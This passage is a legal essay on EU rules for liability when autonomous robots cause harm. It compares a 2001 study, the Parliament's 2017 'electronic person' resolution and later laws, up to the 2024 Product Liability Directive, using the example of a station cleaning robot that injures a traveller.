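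Machinery was originally in Section A too, so manufacturers could have faced two sets of requirements for the same safety component. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B, where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the European Commission must write the relevant requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The same software for detecting people could then come under the AI Act in a surgical robot and under machinery law in a cleaning robot.

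## How the study compares with European proposals and law since 2017

### Artificial persons in 2001

In 2001, the year of the study, Schweighofer also considered whether a machine could be a legal person. He lists his piece in *Auf dem Weg zur ePerson* (pp. 45–54) as "Vorüberlegungen zu künstlichen Personen" ("Preliminary thoughts on artificial persons"), with a subtitle about automatic robots and intelligent software agents. The title shows that he took up the question sixteen years before the European Parliament did, but not how he answered it, and no later author discussed here reports his argument.

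The study's own position on robots as legal persons is unknown too. Nagenborg and colleagues cite its legal chapter several times, but never on this subject. They assume that robots are not persons and have no rights, at least for the near future. They also expect considerable resistance to "artificial humans", because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights puts human dignity first. A reader could mistake these views for the study's, because Nagenborg and colleagues take their definition of a robot from it. The study's known recommendations all place responsibility on people, above all on the keeper, which suggests that its authors did not expect robots to be held responsible themselves. But Schweighofer may well have discussed legal personhood for robots in the 38-page legal chapter.

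The Parliament's resolution cites neither text, and there is no evidence that either influenced the Parliament. In *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, Wendehorst (2020) still uses the short name when describing a dispute over the "e-Person".

### What the Parliament asked for in 2017

The resolution began as a report by the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which Delvaux presented in January 2017 as *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The full Parliament adopted it on 16 February 2017. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, but the European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. On the same day, members rejected a tax on robot owners to support people who lose their jobs to machines (Insurance Journal, 2017).

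This vote gave robots no legal status and was not binding, although people often describe it as the moment when the EU made robots into persons. The Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws itself, so it used its right to request a proposal from the European Commission, which may refuse if it gives reasons. Delvaux told the chamber that robots are not human beings and that nobody intended to treat them as such, according to Kalogeraki (2017), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*.

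The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) starts from the claim that once a robot can make autonomous decisions, the traditional rules no longer identify who has to pay. The Parliament also described the 1985 Product Liability Directive as covering only manufacturing defects. That description was too narrow, because a robot with a dangerous design or inadequate warnings could also be defective under the directive. The Parliament had a stronger point about how much the victim had to prove.

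The resolution asked the Commission to evaluate two bases for liability. Under strict liability, the traveller knocked down by the station's cleaning robot would have to prove only that she was harmed and that the robot's harmful functioning caused the harm. Under the "risk management approach", liability falls on whoever could minimise the risk and deal with its effects, even if someone else was careless. For the station robot, this could be the cleaning company, which decides when and where it runs, or the manufacturer, which can change its software. The resolution contains no test for choosing between them.

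The Parliament also wanted a trainer's responsibility to increase with the robot's capacity to learn and the length of its training. This makes sense for skills that somebody taught the robot, which the Parliament warned against confusing with skills that a robot acquires by itself. The station robot worked out its routes alone, so it may not have had a trainer. The study's rule avoids this difficulty because the keeper is responsible for the robot whoever taught it.

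Paragraph 59 lists the legal solutions that the Commission was to examine:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, paid for by producers or owners
- a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance
- a choice between one fund for all smart autonomous robots and one for each category, with a single fee or regular contributions
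- a registration number that links each robot to its fund in an EU register
- in the long run, the status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then have to make good the damage they cause

The electronic person is therefore the last of six ideas for study. It does not appear in the annex, where the Parliament set out what the requested law should contain. The annex does include a fund, a register and compulsory insurance, possibly taken out by the producer. In the body of the resolution, the Parliament added that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

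With such a register, the traveller could have looked up the number on the cleaning robot and found out who had paid into its fund and what limits applied to property damage. The Parliament did not want the law to restrict compensation for other kinds of harm merely because a machine had caused it. A limit could have reduced the 400 euros for her phone, but the law could not have restricted the 20,000 euros for her injuries and lost earnings just because a robot had caused them. The Parliament also wanted investigators to have access to the source code, input data and construction details when they needed them, and advanced robots to carry a "black box", an idea that Decker traces back to the study.

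### Care, surgery and research

The Parliament's position on care was close to the study's recommendation on page 221. It wanted robots to complement human abilities rather than replace them, and it warned that replacing human contact could dehumanise care. It was more hopeful than the study about the benefits, since robots that take over routine tasks could leave staff more time for patients.

For surgery, the Parliament called for "supervised autonomy", meaning that a human surgeon always makes the initial treatment plan and the final decision to carry it out. Robodoc, which followed the surgeon's plan, would have met this condition. The Parliament also wanted minimum professional requirements for surgeons who use robots.

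The European Parliament's 2017 resolution set a stricter standard for consent than the study, which accepted tacit agreement. Under the voluntary code of conduct annexed to the resolution, robotics engineers should obtain informed consent "prior to any man-machine interaction". Read literally, this would require someone to stop every traveller in a station before a cleaning robot came near. That is hardly workable, and the study's approach suits public places much better, although it leaves open what counts as tacit agreement when a person walks past.

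Only the Parliament's position on technical standards and research funding is known. It asked for internationally harmonised standards and common criteria for deciding where developers may test robots in real surroundings. It wanted more public money for robotics, including enough for research on the social, ethical and legal problems. It also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI that would advise public authorities and might run the register. The EU has not created this agency. The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, deals mainly with general-purpose AI models.

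### Electronic persons: for and against

The main argument for electronic persons is that a victim would know whom to sue, without having to find out whether the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user had made the mistake. The law also has no fixed list of persons and already treats companies as persons. Gless and Seelmann note that ethics and law have always decided by their own norms who counts as a responsible person. In their view, an intelligent agent might need to count as one, if only so that victims have a party from which to claim compensation.

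Teubner makes a more elaborate case in *The Status of Autonomous Software Agents in Private Law*. He distinguishes three risks: an agent may make its own decisions, it may work so closely with people that nobody can separate their contributions, or it may be so entangled with other computers that no single machine is the cause. He proposes a legal status suited to each risk. For an agent's own decisions, he would treat it somewhat like an employee and make the user liable for its mistakes. This "partial" legal capacity is very different from making a robot pay its own debts, although people often discuss the two together.

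In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed the Parliament's idea in an open letter to the Commission. They rejected its premise that nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots, and thought it overestimated what robots could do and drew too much on science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of legal personhood fits robots. Treating robots as natural persons would give them human rights, such as a right to dignity. The company model requires humans to represent and direct the legal person, and the trust model requires a human trustee.

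The legal part of the letter is only partly convincing. Hardly anyone was proposing to treat robots like humans, and a company can sue and own property without having human dignity. A statute could also name a human representative for each robot. The harder problem is that a robot owns nothing, so somebody has to provide the assets from which it pays. Suppose the cleaning company gives its robot 10,000 euros and the law makes only the robot liable. The traveller, who lost 20,400 euros, is then 10,400 euros short, while the company keeps the profits from the robot's work.

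The law could require enough insurance to cover such claims, as supporters can point out, but that insurance would protect the traveller equally well if the company were insured instead of the robot. The law could also keep the company liable alongside the robot, but then the new status would add very little.

The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies, to which Wendehorst belonged, used much the same reasoning in its November 2019 report. It found legal personality unnecessary because existing persons or organisations can be held liable for the harm that even fully autonomous systems cause. It warned that electronic persons with their own funds would in effect cap liability, and that victims would then try to claim against the people behind them, as they do with companies that cannot pay. The group preferred strict liability for operators of technology that can typically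 cause significant harm in public spaces. It also proposed that if a system failed to record data that it should have, courts should presume the fact that the missing data would have helped to prove.

Schweighofer returned to the subject as one of nine members of Austria's robotics council, the Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz. The council's 2018 white paper, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten*, deals briefly with liability. The council wrote that even when a robot acts autonomously, the law must attribute the wrongful conduct to its keeper, owner, user or manufacturer, and that a system error is not in itself a wrong. It saw more need to spell out rules and standards for using robots than to change the principles of the law on damages. It considered stricter maintenance duties and more use of strict liability or product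 liability possible.

This passage omits the reversed burden of proof that Schweighofer proposed in 2001. He may still have supported it, since the text is a short overview that nine people approved. Strict liability would in any case go further than his old proposal. The council wrote that the question of legal personality for robots was not a priority but would need further work. This position was more open than the expert group's a year later.

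### What became law

The Parliament soon gave up the idea. In October 2020 it stated in a second resolution that AI systems have no legal personality, and it included a full draft regulation on the liability of AI operators. Under the draft, an operator was someone who controls a risk connected with the system and benefits from its use, which is close to a keeper. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for death or injury up to two million euros and for property damage up to one million, and would have to be insured.

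For all other AI systems, the Parliament's draft contained almost the same rule as the study. The operator would be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault. It could do this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. It could not excuse itself by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The study limited its rule to robots that can learn, whereas the draft covered AI in general. The draft also explained much more clearly what a careful keeper has to do.

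The rule for the station robot would have depended on a list of high-risk systems. An earlier version of the text by the rapporteur, Axel Voss, listed "autonomous public places cleaning devices", so the cleaning company would have been strictly liable under that version. The Parliament left the list out of the text it adopted.

The Commission did not take up the draft. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach had led to the system's harmful output. The traveller would still have had to show a breach, unless the company had withheld evidence that a court had ordered it to disclose.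 In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

The Commission had more success with the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which it proposed on the same day. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software as a product, whether sold inside a robot or separately, and removes the 500-euro threshold. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective.

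Victims still have to prove the harm, the defect and the causal link, but several rules make this easier. If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

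If the cleaning robot comes onto the market in 2027, the traveller can now ask for its recordings, which the manufacturer must disclose if it has them. Recordings that contain only thousands of changed weights no longer ruin her claim, because she has to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer will probably reply that the robot learned its dangerous route after delivery. Under the directive's preamble, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. If she wins, she receives 20,400 euros, including 400 for her phone, or 20,000 if she used the phone only for work.

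She may still lose against the manufacturer, which might show that the robot was as safe as people could expect or rely on the development risk defence, which the new directive keeps. She would then have to claim against the cleaning company, and her position in Germany would be much the same as in 2001. The directive's rules on evidence do not apply to a claim against a keeper for carelessness, and no general rule reverses the burden of proof for robots. In 2021 Germany extended the strict liability of car keepers to slow vehicles with an autonomous driving function, which had been exempt. But those rules are for vehicles in public traffic and are unlikely to cover a machine that cleans a station concourse.

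The table compares the study and the 2017 resolution with the law for robots that come onto the German market after 9 December 2026.

| | Study (2001) | Parliament's resolution (2017) | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The keeper of a robot that can learn | Open; for now, always a human | The manufacturer for defects; the keeper if at fault |
| What the victim must prove | The harm, and that the robot caused it | Under strict liability, the harm and its link to the robot's harmful functioning | Against the manufacturer: harm, defect and causal link, with the help of presumptions. Against the keeper: harm, cause and fault |
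| What the defendant must prove | That the keeper was not at fault | Not specified | The manufacturer must rebut any presumption or prove a defence |
| Insurance | No recommendation known | Compulsory, with an additional fund | No general duty for robots |
| Legal status of robots | No position known | Electronic persons as an option to study for the long run | None |

Germany and Austria must each pass national legislation to put the directive into effect, also by 9 December 2026. The German justice ministry published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025. A directive does not by itself create duties between a victim and a private manufacturer. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses out may have a claim against the state.

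The old rules will matter for years, because the rules that apply depend on when the individual robot came onto the market, not when the accident happened. If the cleaning company took delivery of its robot in November 2026 and it knocks someone down in 2033, the victim's claim against the manufacturer still falls under the 1985 rules.
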